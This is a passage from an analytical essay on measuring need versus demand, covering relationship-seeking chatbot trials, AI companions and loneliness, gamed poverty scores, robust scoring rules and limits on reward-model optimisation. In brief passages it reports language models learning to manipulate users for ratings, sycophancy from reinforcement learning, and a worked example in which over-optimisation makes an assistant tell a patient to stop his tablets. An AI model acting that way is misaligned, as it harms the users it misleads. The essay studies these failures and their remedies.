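The mathematics alone doesn't show that the influence on Bob is bad. If the system taught poetry to a pupil who hated the first lesson and loved all the later ones, the numbers could be the same, but most people would approve, as Hayek did of teachers who create a taste for literature. Telling the two cases apart requires information that isn't in the user's preferences before or after the change, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false or whether the new want leaves the person worse off.

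The examples are invented and the model assumes that designers know how users will change, so it shows what would be rewarded, not what real products do. The experiments with simulated users described earlier showed that language models can learn to manipulate people for better ratings. Records from real products are harder to interpret. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that people who keep choosing something may be showing an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both, and that a user's next request to an assistant may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different versions of a product.

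### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), with 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. For four weeks in spring 2025, these participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions again a month later.

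The researchers varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and takes a personal interest in the user. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings from −1 to +1, to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or British policy, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

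The table compares everyone whose chatbot was warmer than the original model with everyone whose chatbot was colder. The scales run from 0 to 100, except for the two health measures.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No clear change |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 | Advantage shrank |
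| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Difference grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Assessed at the end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Assessed at the end |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | Assessed at the end |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. People usually want what they like, but someone can crave a drug more while enjoying it less. The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found each conversation, and wanting mainly by how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended.

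The warm chatbots were much more engaging at first, but their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19. After 20 sessions, the warm chatbots had lost most of their advantage. Participants' sadness about ending the conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warm chatbots. Much of this increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. With the warm chatbots, liking therefore fell as wanting rose, although people still liked them slightly better than the cold ones at the end.

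The evidence for wanting is less direct than it would be in ordinary life, because participants were paid to follow a fixed schedule and the researchers could not observe how often they would have chosen to talk to the chatbot. For a measure that did not rely on self-report, the researchers let participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. But people with warm chatbots were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

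Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting rose or fell. They treat wanting the chatbot more while liking it less as a sign of dependency, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown the pattern if the two had moved independently, and the 23% figure is therefore not alarming by itself. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Warm chatbots added about one more such person for every 23 users, and warm chatbots that discussed emotional matters added about one for every 11, compared with cold ones that discussed politics.

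The extra wanting brought no measurable benefit. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection before and after the month. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after a cold one, but this effect faded too.

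These comparisons are with a colder chatbot rather than no chatbot, so both kinds could have helped or harmed people equally. Comparing daily users with people who had a single session gives some idea of the effect of daily use, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People who discussed emotional matters every day ended the month with about the same emotional health as those who did so once. People who discussed politics every day did better than those who did so once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more useful, without directly harming people.

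A company that tested these chatbots only in single conversations would have found the 11-point advantage but missed the later effects. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the experimental model set to 0.3. Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at about 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. Developers who followed users' first impressions would therefore have had reason to make their models somewhat warmer.

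### Companions and lonely people

Participants in that experiment were ordinary adults, and most had not been looking for company. People who seek out AI companions may need company more, and Braybrooke lists companionship among the things everyone needs. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

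The share of people who wanted companionship varied with how the researchers measured it. 11.8% chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the chatbot they used most. Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being, measured by the average of six survey questions on matters such as life satisfaction and loneliness. They scored 0.48 lower (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70) than other users who used chatbots equally intensively and were similar in age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. The difference was larger among people who used chatbots more intensively or told them more about themselves, but neither pattern appeared when the researchers identified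 companionship from people's descriptions. Overall, more intensive users had higher well-being, except in the smaller group with chat histories, where there was no clear link.

The researchers surveyed people once and did not assign anyone to use a companion, so the results can't show whether companions lower well-being, unhappy people seek them out, or something else causes both. Suppose a companion raises every user's well-being score by 0.5, but the people who choose one start a point below everyone else. The survey would find companion users 0.5 points lower, and companions would look harmful even though they had helped every user. For the same reason, the results can't show whether intensive use causes the higher well-being linked to it.

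Some of the results suggest that isolation leads people to companions. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason. The difference in well-being was only 0.22 in a model that accounted for the number of close friends and relatives but not for how intensively participants used chatbots. The university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), overstates the findings. Zhang and colleagues found that companionship use was linked to lower well-being about as strongly whether people had many close ties or few. They therefore also found no sign that companions made up for a lack of friends.

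Following people over time gives better evidence about whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. If both effects are real, demand for chatbot companionship could keep growing because chatbots fail to meet the need behind it. But the link between chatbot use and later isolation disappeared when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, and they warn that their analysis was exploratory. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate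 feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

Other studies have found that AI companions reduce loneliness. In one set of experiments, talking to one worked about as well as talking to a person and better than watching videos. Participants also underestimated how much it would help, so their demand for it may have been too low. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer trial in which people regularly shared their feelings with Replika. After one, three and five months, they were less lonely than a comparison group that had access to counselling and health events.

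UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with a less favourable result. Researchers assigned 296 first-year students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used chatbots for four weeks, and neither the kind of conversation nor the use of a voice had a significant effect on loneliness. Everyone in that experiment used a chatbot, so it could not test whether using one helps.

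The trials disagree partly because they compare chatbots with different alternatives. A chatbot may be better company than a video and worse than a classmate, so its value to a lonely person depends on what it replaces. The students had hundreds of possible friends nearby, and the researchers introduced them to one. A housebound widower with nobody to text might gain more from a chatbot than the students did, but he might also stop looking for human company if the chatbot makes his evenings bearable.

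## What goes wrong when need is measured directly

If demand is a poor guide to need, governments could use another measure, but it would also be a proxy because nobody can observe a need directly. Nurses and survey teams can assess people who never ask for anything. But when an official records a family's roof, floor and schooling, those details are also an imperfect guide to what the family needs.

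Many governments use a proxy means test to decide who is poor. Where few families have payslips or tax returns, officials can't easily check incomes, so they score each household on a few visible features that tend to go with poverty. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017), writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, give the size of the household and the sex of its head as examples.

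### Colombia's poverty score

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed families in poorer neighbourhoods for a Census of the Poor. A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education, income and family members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people. Local officials received the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, scores bunched just below 47 and dropped off sharply above it, and the drop grew until 2003. Household surveys that had no effect on anyone's benefits showed no such drop, so changes in the economy can't explain it.

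Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and mostly got the same totals, so most of the cheating had taken place in the answers. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month, and 97% of these people scored below the cut-off. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31 and were recorded as having the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same person had entered their data.

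This suggests that officials were more responsible for the cheating than families, although there were also stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children. Local politicians had a motive, since insurance could win votes, and the drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested. Before officials had the formula, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews around elections. Camacho and Conover also found some evidence of less cheating where newspapers sold more copies and there were more community organisations.

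*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) puts the manipulation at 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget. That money may still have gone to people in need. In a national survey from 1993, people who scored exactly 47 lived on an average of 15% of the minimum wage each, and those who scored 48 can't have been much richer. Because the cut-off gave insurance to one family and none to a nearly identical one, families near it could gain a lot from a small lie.

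Families can also cheat without an official's help. Björkegren and colleagues report that Indonesian households under-reported their flat-screen televisions by 16% in a follow-up survey after the government added a question about them to a census. The economists who ran that experiment found no fall in actual television sales, which suggests that households were hiding televisions rather than going without them.

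### A scoring rule that expects manipulation

Governments can keep a formula secret, but then people can't check or challenge the decisions, and the formula can still leak. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) designed a rule to work even when everyone knows it. They tested it in Nairobi with an app that recorded how people used their phones, similar to the apps Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan.

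Suppose a rule pays a person β cents for each extra call, and that making x more calls than usual costs him ½cx² cents' worth of trouble. He does best when

x = β / c.

People change a behaviour most when the rule rewards it heavily or when it is easy to change. To estimate how hard each behaviour is to change, the researchers randomly offered participants small payments for particular behaviours, such as each text they sent that week. They then chose weights that would predict people's characteristics from how they would behave once the rule applied to them, whereas a standard rule uses weights that work best when nobody has a reason to change.

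The table shows both rules for identifying people with high incomes. A negative weight means that the behaviour lowered the payment.

| Behaviour during the week | Standard rule, cents each | Robust rule, cents each | Difficulty of changing it (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |
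| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.480 |

According to the formula, a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week in response to the standard rule's weight on texts sent, and about 3 fewer in response to the robust rule's. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so the researchers could not correct for gaming by subtracting the same change for everyone, and a high score partly reflected skill at gaming.

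In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some participants also saw the payment formula. In one example from Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix, the payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, while those who did not see it often changed theirs in the wrong direction.

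The researchers measured error as the difference between each payment and the payment the participant's true characteristics called for. Across all the characteristics, the standard rule had a typical error of $3.78 when it was secret and $4.64 when it was disclosed, an increase of 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error of $4.13, 9.3% more than the secret standard rule. Its advantage over the disclosed standard rule was statistically significant for all the characteristics together, but not for income alone.

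Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, so the robust rule protected a weak measure. The method also assumes that the people being scored do the manipulating and that some behaviours are harder for them to change than others. A Colombian official could enter a false answer about schooling as easily as one about the roof, so changing the weights would have done little to stop him.

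### Poor households that look less poor

A proxy means test misclassifies some households even when everyone is honest. Analysts survey how much a sample of households consume, find the weights on visible features that best predict consumption, and use those weights to score everyone else. The test's exclusion error is the share of poor households that it rejects, and its inclusion error is the share of accepted households that are not poor.

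A family that illness has just made poor may have the same roof and schooling as its healthy neighbours, so a formula that predicts consumption from such visible features gives it the same score. Because the formula misses these differences, predicted consumption varies less than actual consumption, and too few households are predicted to fall below the poverty line. Suppose a government sets the line to cover the poorest 20%, the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution, and the visible features explain half of its variance. If the predictions are also normally distributed, only about 12% of households will be predicted to fall below the line.

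| Households the government accepts | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Those with predicted consumption below the poverty line (12% of all households) | 61% | 33% |
| The 20% with the lowest scores | 43% | 43% |

The first method would turn away most of the poor. A finance ministry might still consider it a success, because it would accept fewer than 5% of the households that are not poor.

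In *A poor means test?* (2018), Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle found a similar pattern in data from nine African countries. Standard tests helped to filter out people who were not poor but excluded many who were. Methods that focused on predicting the consumption of poorer households generally did better. Their 2016 working paper on the same research found that, even with a budget large enough to end poverty if the government could identify every poor household, none of the methods would reduce the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. Paying everyone the same amount, without a test, did as well or almost as well.

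The surveys used to judge these tests also contain errors. According to *A very poor means test?*, mistakes in reported consumption make the tests look more accurate than they are when the poverty line is a fixed amount. With a line of $1.25 a day, allowing for these mistakes raised the estimated frequency of targeting errors by 10% to 34%. The mistakes mattered little when a programme aimed to reach a fixed share of households, such as the poorest 30%, because they hardly changed how households ranked. Brown and colleagues point out that even an accurate household survey can miss poor people, since members of one household may not live equally well. For example, a widow who eats last in her son's comfortable house is not counted as poor.

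### Phone records in Togo

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Togo had no complete register of households from which to find the poorest. The government worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly to send emergency cash to people whose phone records suggested they were poor. The researchers surveyed a sample of phone users and trained an algorithm to recognise how poorer people used their phones. The algorithm then ranked other subscribers in the country's poorest districts.

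Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues evaluated the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). The method made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in certain areas. But it made 9% to 35% more errors of this kind than methods that would have needed a full register. Phone data were therefore a good choice for Togo in an emergency, but would be a worse one for a country that already has a good register.

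A later study in Afghanistan, by Aiken and other colleagues, had more favourable results. Phone data identified extremely poor households almost as accurately as surveys of consumption or wealth, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The two studies are hard to compare because they covered different populations and defined poverty differently. In both countries, phone data could not identify people who did not use a phone, some of whom were probably among the poorest.

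The Togolese payments were also an emergency measure, so people had little time to learn how to qualify. If a government used phone records every year, some people would work out which habits to change, and the Kenyan experiment suggests they would start with how they text.

### What planners can't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that no planner could collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because much of it concerns particular times and places and is known to the people there. For example, a shipper may know that a half-empty ship is about to leave. A central authority loses this knowledge when it compiles statistics, because it has to treat things as alike even when they differ in location or quality.

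Hayek thought prices solved much of the problem. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for it. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without having to know why. Those who can easily switch to something else do so, leaving more for those who can't.

A poverty score, like the statistics Hayek described, leaves out knowledge of particular circumstances. Two families with the same score may need quite different things, perhaps because one has a sick child and the other a leaking roof. Each family knows its own problem, which is one reason to give poor people cash rather than goods chosen by officials.

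But prices reflect only what people can offer to pay, so Hayek's argument does not show that rice will go to the people who need it most. People also don't know everything relevant about themselves. The bus driver can't feel his blood pressure, though he knows more than any official about his shifts, debts and dislike of pills.

### Who should decide

Even an official who measures a need correctly may not be entitled to act on it. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment. They need exercise for their health and want the extension only because of their particular aims, but they know this and still prefer the extension. Griffin thought it would be odd if others were obliged to provide the equipment, which the scholars value less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example to illustrate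 the objection that distributing by need is paternalistic.

Other critics worry that help makes the people who receive it dependent. Adam Smith thought that nothing corrupts the mind as much as dependency, and that trade in a free market makes people more independent. On this view, a state that decides what people need may discourage them from looking after themselves.

Some defenders of need, including Braybrooke, Doyal and Gough, would have people in need help decide what counts as a need and how to meet it. This makes paternalism less likely, but it brings back some of the problems of relying on demand. People who attend public meetings tend to have time and confidence, and people who have stopped hoping for a clinic may not ask for one.

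Another reply is to distinguish a need from the things that could satisfy it. The scholars need exercise, but they could get it by walking, so they can choose the library without giving up their health. Defenders can also deny that every need outweighs every want. A mild need for exercise equipment may count for less than a strong wish for books, while a need for an operation counts for more. Griffin's example is persuasive partly because the scholars would lose so little without the equipment. If the choice were between a library and clean water, far fewer people would think that others should provide whichever the scholars preferred.

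A health service can count the driver as needing treatment without forcing him to take tablets. But it still has to decide how much to spend on treatment that people may refuse. If it sets aside money for every driver who needs tablets, some of that money will go unused while other patients wait.

### Life satisfaction as a target

Governments could avoid much of this dispute by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, as some economists recommend. People would then judge for themselves, and the poor would count as much as the rich. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball support collecting such answers but doubt that a single score would make a good target. Their published paper omits their argument about Goodhart's law, which appears in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a 2019 post on Kimball's blog, Supply Side Liberal.

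A satisfaction score may give the wrong weight to some of the things people care about. Suppose a unit of spending on income support adds 1 to people's well-being and a unit on parks adds 0.8, but they add 0.5 and 0.8 to satisfaction scores. As long as a growing economy pays for more of both, satisfaction is a good guide to how people are doing. But a government that tries to maximise satisfaction will move money from income support to parks, and each unit it moves will raise the score by 0.3 and lower well-being by 0.2.

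The post suggests that satisfaction scores might also give too little weight to the future and to people in other countries. A well-meaning government could then spend too little on education and foreign aid. We can be sure that a score won't backfire as a target only if we know that it can never rise while well-being falls.

Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and the economist Alex Rees-Jones had earlier asked people to make hypothetical choices. Participants were more likely to choose options with higher incomes than to expect those options to make them happier or more satisfied. Kimball and his co-authors take this as a sign that satisfaction scores undervalue what money buys. But this treats people's choices as the standard, and people may overestimate how much good a higher income would do them. The evidence shows that choices and satisfaction disagree, but not which is wrong. Satisfaction scores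 also have the problem Sen saw in the Singur health survey, where deprived widows hardly ever reported poor health.

### Comparing the errors

| | Measures of demand | Direct measures of need |
|---|---|---|
| People they tend to miss | Those who can't pay, don't know that help exists, don't feel the need or have given up hope | Those whose need is too recent, unusual or private to show in the recorded features |
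| People they tend to overcount | Those who are rich, tempted or persuaded | Those who look needy on paper but are not |
| People who can manipulate them | Sellers, advisers and applicants | Officials, interviewers, experts who set the standard and the people they assess |

Direct measures of need and measures of demand often miss different people. A blood pressure check would find the bus driver, who will never appear in the pharmacy's sales. A poverty score would miss a farmer with a solid roof whose crop failed last month, but he would have joined a queue for free food the day it failed. He can correct a measure of demand by asking for help, whereas he would have to persuade an official to overrule a poverty score.

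An official with access to a poverty register can change thousands of records in a day. A seller who wants to inflate demand has to influence customers one at a time or through advertising, and rival sellers may be trying to win the same customers. But someone who checks the register can find the altered records, as Camacho and Conover did, because 45,000 people with the same score are easy to notice. It is much harder to tell from a sales figure which customers needed what they bought.

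## Ways to narrow the gap

Platforms and AI companies cannot tell from a click or a thumbs-up whether the user needed what they got, just as a sales figure does not show whether buyers needed what they bought. Researchers have proposed improving the evidence, optimising for it less strongly, or changing the target. Each of these repairs relies on a new measure or judgement that can fail in its own way.

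### Signals other than engagement

Platforms can rank content by more than clicks and viewing time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public and leaked evidence and a one-day workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute.

One extra signal is a quality score, which is the same for every viewer and marks an item down for faults such as clickbait. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted sensationalist videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. Platforms typically test a change for only a week or two before launching it, so a typical test would have made both quality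 scores look like a mistake.

The platforms judged these scores mainly by retention, which is whether people keep coming back. Retention is harder to inflate than clicks, but it still measures demand. The students in the TikTok study kept using the app even though most active users would have preferred a world without it.

Five of the seven platforms also surveyed a small random sample of users about particular posts, then trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on the wording, and several platforms tried out questions until they found some that agreed with their existing quality scores, so the results partly reflect the company's own opinion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can then use an innocuous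 question to justify a more controversial decision to demote certain posts.

Buttons such as "see less" give users more direct control, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use them. Even so, when Facebook used clicks on the X beside a post to predict what people would dislike, a survey measure of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%. Some people also use such buttons to try to stop others from seeing a post.

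*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A box below the video, shown on about 0.5% of views, asked viewers whether they were satisfied. Fewer than 2% of viewers clicked on it, so the company received less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, ranking partly by these answers raised satisfied responses by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time by 0.6% and 0.5%.

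The survey box appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who left at once could not say they disliked it. Li and colleagues checked the survey by showing that satisfied viewers also watched and liked more than usual. This is somewhat reassuring about the answers, but the company learns something new only where they disagree with behaviour.

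*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports live tests of a correction for bias in satisfaction data, including one that added the correction to Li and colleagues' system. The researchers measured satisfaction by retention, time in the app, videos watched, likes and similar actions, so they checked the result using engagement, which they had distrusted at the start.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent field trial that used outcomes platforms seldom measure. The researchers used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 American election campaign. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted things like compassionate comments, credible news or posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value.

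| Outcome over six months, all five rankings together | Effect |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings about one's own party and the other (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

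The effects are small, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers. The decline in positive experiences came mainly from the rankings that added news or showed posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the added posts may have displaced ones users valued. The rankings gave people what researchers thought would be good for society, which is closer to Bradshaw's normative need than to felt need. A platform might have dropped the rankings if it judged them by users' reports, but would have kept them if it judged them by hostility between parties.

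### Asking people or watching them

Platforms could also ask people to describe the feed they want, though the results seem to depend on how they ask. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people whose feed was based on an interview preferred it to a baseline feed 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. Among people who wrote out their preferences by hand in a structured format, the figures were 33% and 28%. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also presents ranking by stated preferences as a promising complement to engagement. But its young American participants designed feeds for imagined people, which is weak evidence of what they would want in their own feeds.

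In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared asking people what they want with watching what they choose. They had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them later. The participants then made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many the agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent had | New choices predicted |
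|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's past choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |

Past choices were better predictors than written instructions by less than half a question out of 13. But two well-chosen ones were enough to predict as much as the instructions did.

Participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while those the AI wrote from the same choices averaged 1,546 and predicted about as well as the choices themselves. Some preferences are also hard to state as a rule. Many people would take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, although the second pair just divides both probabilities by four. Someone who writes "play it safe" has described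 only the first decision. The more often participants chose in ways like this, the less accurate both methods became, especially the instructions.

Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants, and instructions were better for 28%. Participants could decide which of the two the agent would use, but where one was better they picked it only 56% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

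The agent succeeded whenever it predicted what a person would choose next, so its success doesn't show that choices reveal needs. An agent that watched the bus driver ignore his prescription for thirteen months would correctly predict that he would ignore it in the fourteenth. The lotteries also left out most of what separates choice from need. Participants could see the odds and had no habit to resist, and nobody was trying to sell them anything. Ellis and Huang leave to later research the cases where stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because of impatience.

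When the two kinds of evidence conflict, a system has to choose which to follow. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A person's stated intentions may therefore count for more with one company's assistant than with another's.

### Working out why people chose

A system that modeled why people chose something could give less weight to choices made from habit or temptation. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to sonar. Developers need psychology to infer a preference from a click, just as a submarine's crew needs physics to work out a distance from the time a sound takes to come back. More clicks would help developers predict the next one, but would not help them learn whether the user was glad to have clicked.

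An audit that the paper cites found that Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, although users told researchers they valued both about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on slower, more deliberate choices, did not show the same pattern. The researchers inferred that the feed had learned a bias from people's quick reactions.

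Developers could look for such problems by comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Suppose users click on posts by friends of another race 20% less often than on similar posts, but finish reading them only 10% less often. The difference suggests that quick reactions exaggerate the bias, but it doesn't show what users would choose on full reflection. If the gap shrinks by ten points with each step towards reflection, it will be 0% at the next step, but if it halves each time, it will be 5%. Choosing between these predictions requires a mathematical theory of how automatic behaviour works, and psychologists seldom state their theories so precisely.

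Surveys can supply some of the missing information. A company could ask a few thousand people which posts they were glad to have seen, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use that relationship to estimate what other users would say. These estimates would share the weaknesses of surveys, but imperfect corrections can still be useful. Search engines improved after eye-tracking studies showed that people click on the top results partly because they are at the top. Correcting the label of the American health algorithm was easier because its makers had separate records of illness.

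Narrowing the gap also has a theoretical limit. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes a proof by Mindermann and Armstrong that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour without knowing how rational the person is, even with a record of what the person would do in every situation. The driver may be acting sensibly on a strong dislike of pills or foolishly on a wish for a long life, and both explanations fit everything he does. Mindermann and Armstrong also showed that preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem.

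Developers must therefore bring in an outside theory of the mind, which becomes the new proxy. If the theory treats reading as deliberate and watching silly videos as automatic, the system will class a tired nurse's evening of videos as a mistake. Even a perfect theory would reveal only what people want, so it could not reveal the driver's blood pressure, which is not a state of mind.

### Optimising less

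Developers can also accept that their measure is faulty and optimise less strongly for it. Suppose the driver asks a chat assistant whether he can skip his tablets. Before any optimisation, 60% of its answers would be vague, 39% would be helpful and 1% would tell him he can stop taking them because he feels so well. A reward model scores these answers 0, 2 and 4, with the last kind scoring highest because it is so pleasant to read. Their real value to him is 0, 2 and −10.

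Developers could stop early, for example by having the assistant write four answers and choosing the best instead of writing a hundred. They could also impose a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Li and colleagues give the standard formula for the result:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β),

where a larger β means a heavier penalty. A third method is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). The system ranks the answers that the starting model might give, keeps a fixed top share of them, and picks one at random from that share.

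| Method | Vague | Helpful | Harmful | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.68 |
| Best of 4 answers | 13% | 83% | 4% | 1.27 |
| Best of 100 answers | 0% | 37% | 63% | −5.61 |
| Heavy penalty (β = 2) | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.80 |
| Light penalty (β = 0.5) | 1% | 41% | 58% | −4.94 |
| Random choice from the top 20% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 1.40 |
| Always the highest score | 0% | 0% | 100% | −10.00 |

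All three methods beat the starting model in their milder forms, but an extreme score affects them differently. If the reward model gave the harmful answer 10 instead of 4, the system with the heavy penalty would give that answer 47% of the time, and the average value would fall to −4.05. The other methods would give the same results as before, because they use only the order of the scores. This matters if the errors have heavy tails, as in the home-help examples. A system that picks from the top 20% can make any kind of answer at most five times as common as it was at the start.

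A developer who could see the real values in the last column wouldn't need these methods, because they could train on those values directly. Without them, the developer has to guess how many answers to compare or how large to make the penalty. They could ask doctors to check a sample of answers at each setting, but a small sample may include none of the rare answers that cause harm.

All three methods also treat the starting model as a standard of acceptable behaviour. If that model is already sycophantic, as the assistant in Sharma and colleagues' study was before reinforcement learning, staying close to it preserves the sycophancy. In the example, if 30% of the starting answers had been harmful, the top 20% would all have been harmful.

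### Limits on changing the user

Weaker optimisation reduces a system's incentive to change its users, but doesn't limit the change itself. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on that change. A system would pursue its best estimate of users' well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions. For example, it should avoid setting users' short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and it should lead to a result they endorse at the end. It should also not make their factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

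The fifth condition is a budget for influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance in week t between a user's preferences with the system and what they would have been under some baseline, such as no system at all. The system must satisfy

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ in every week.

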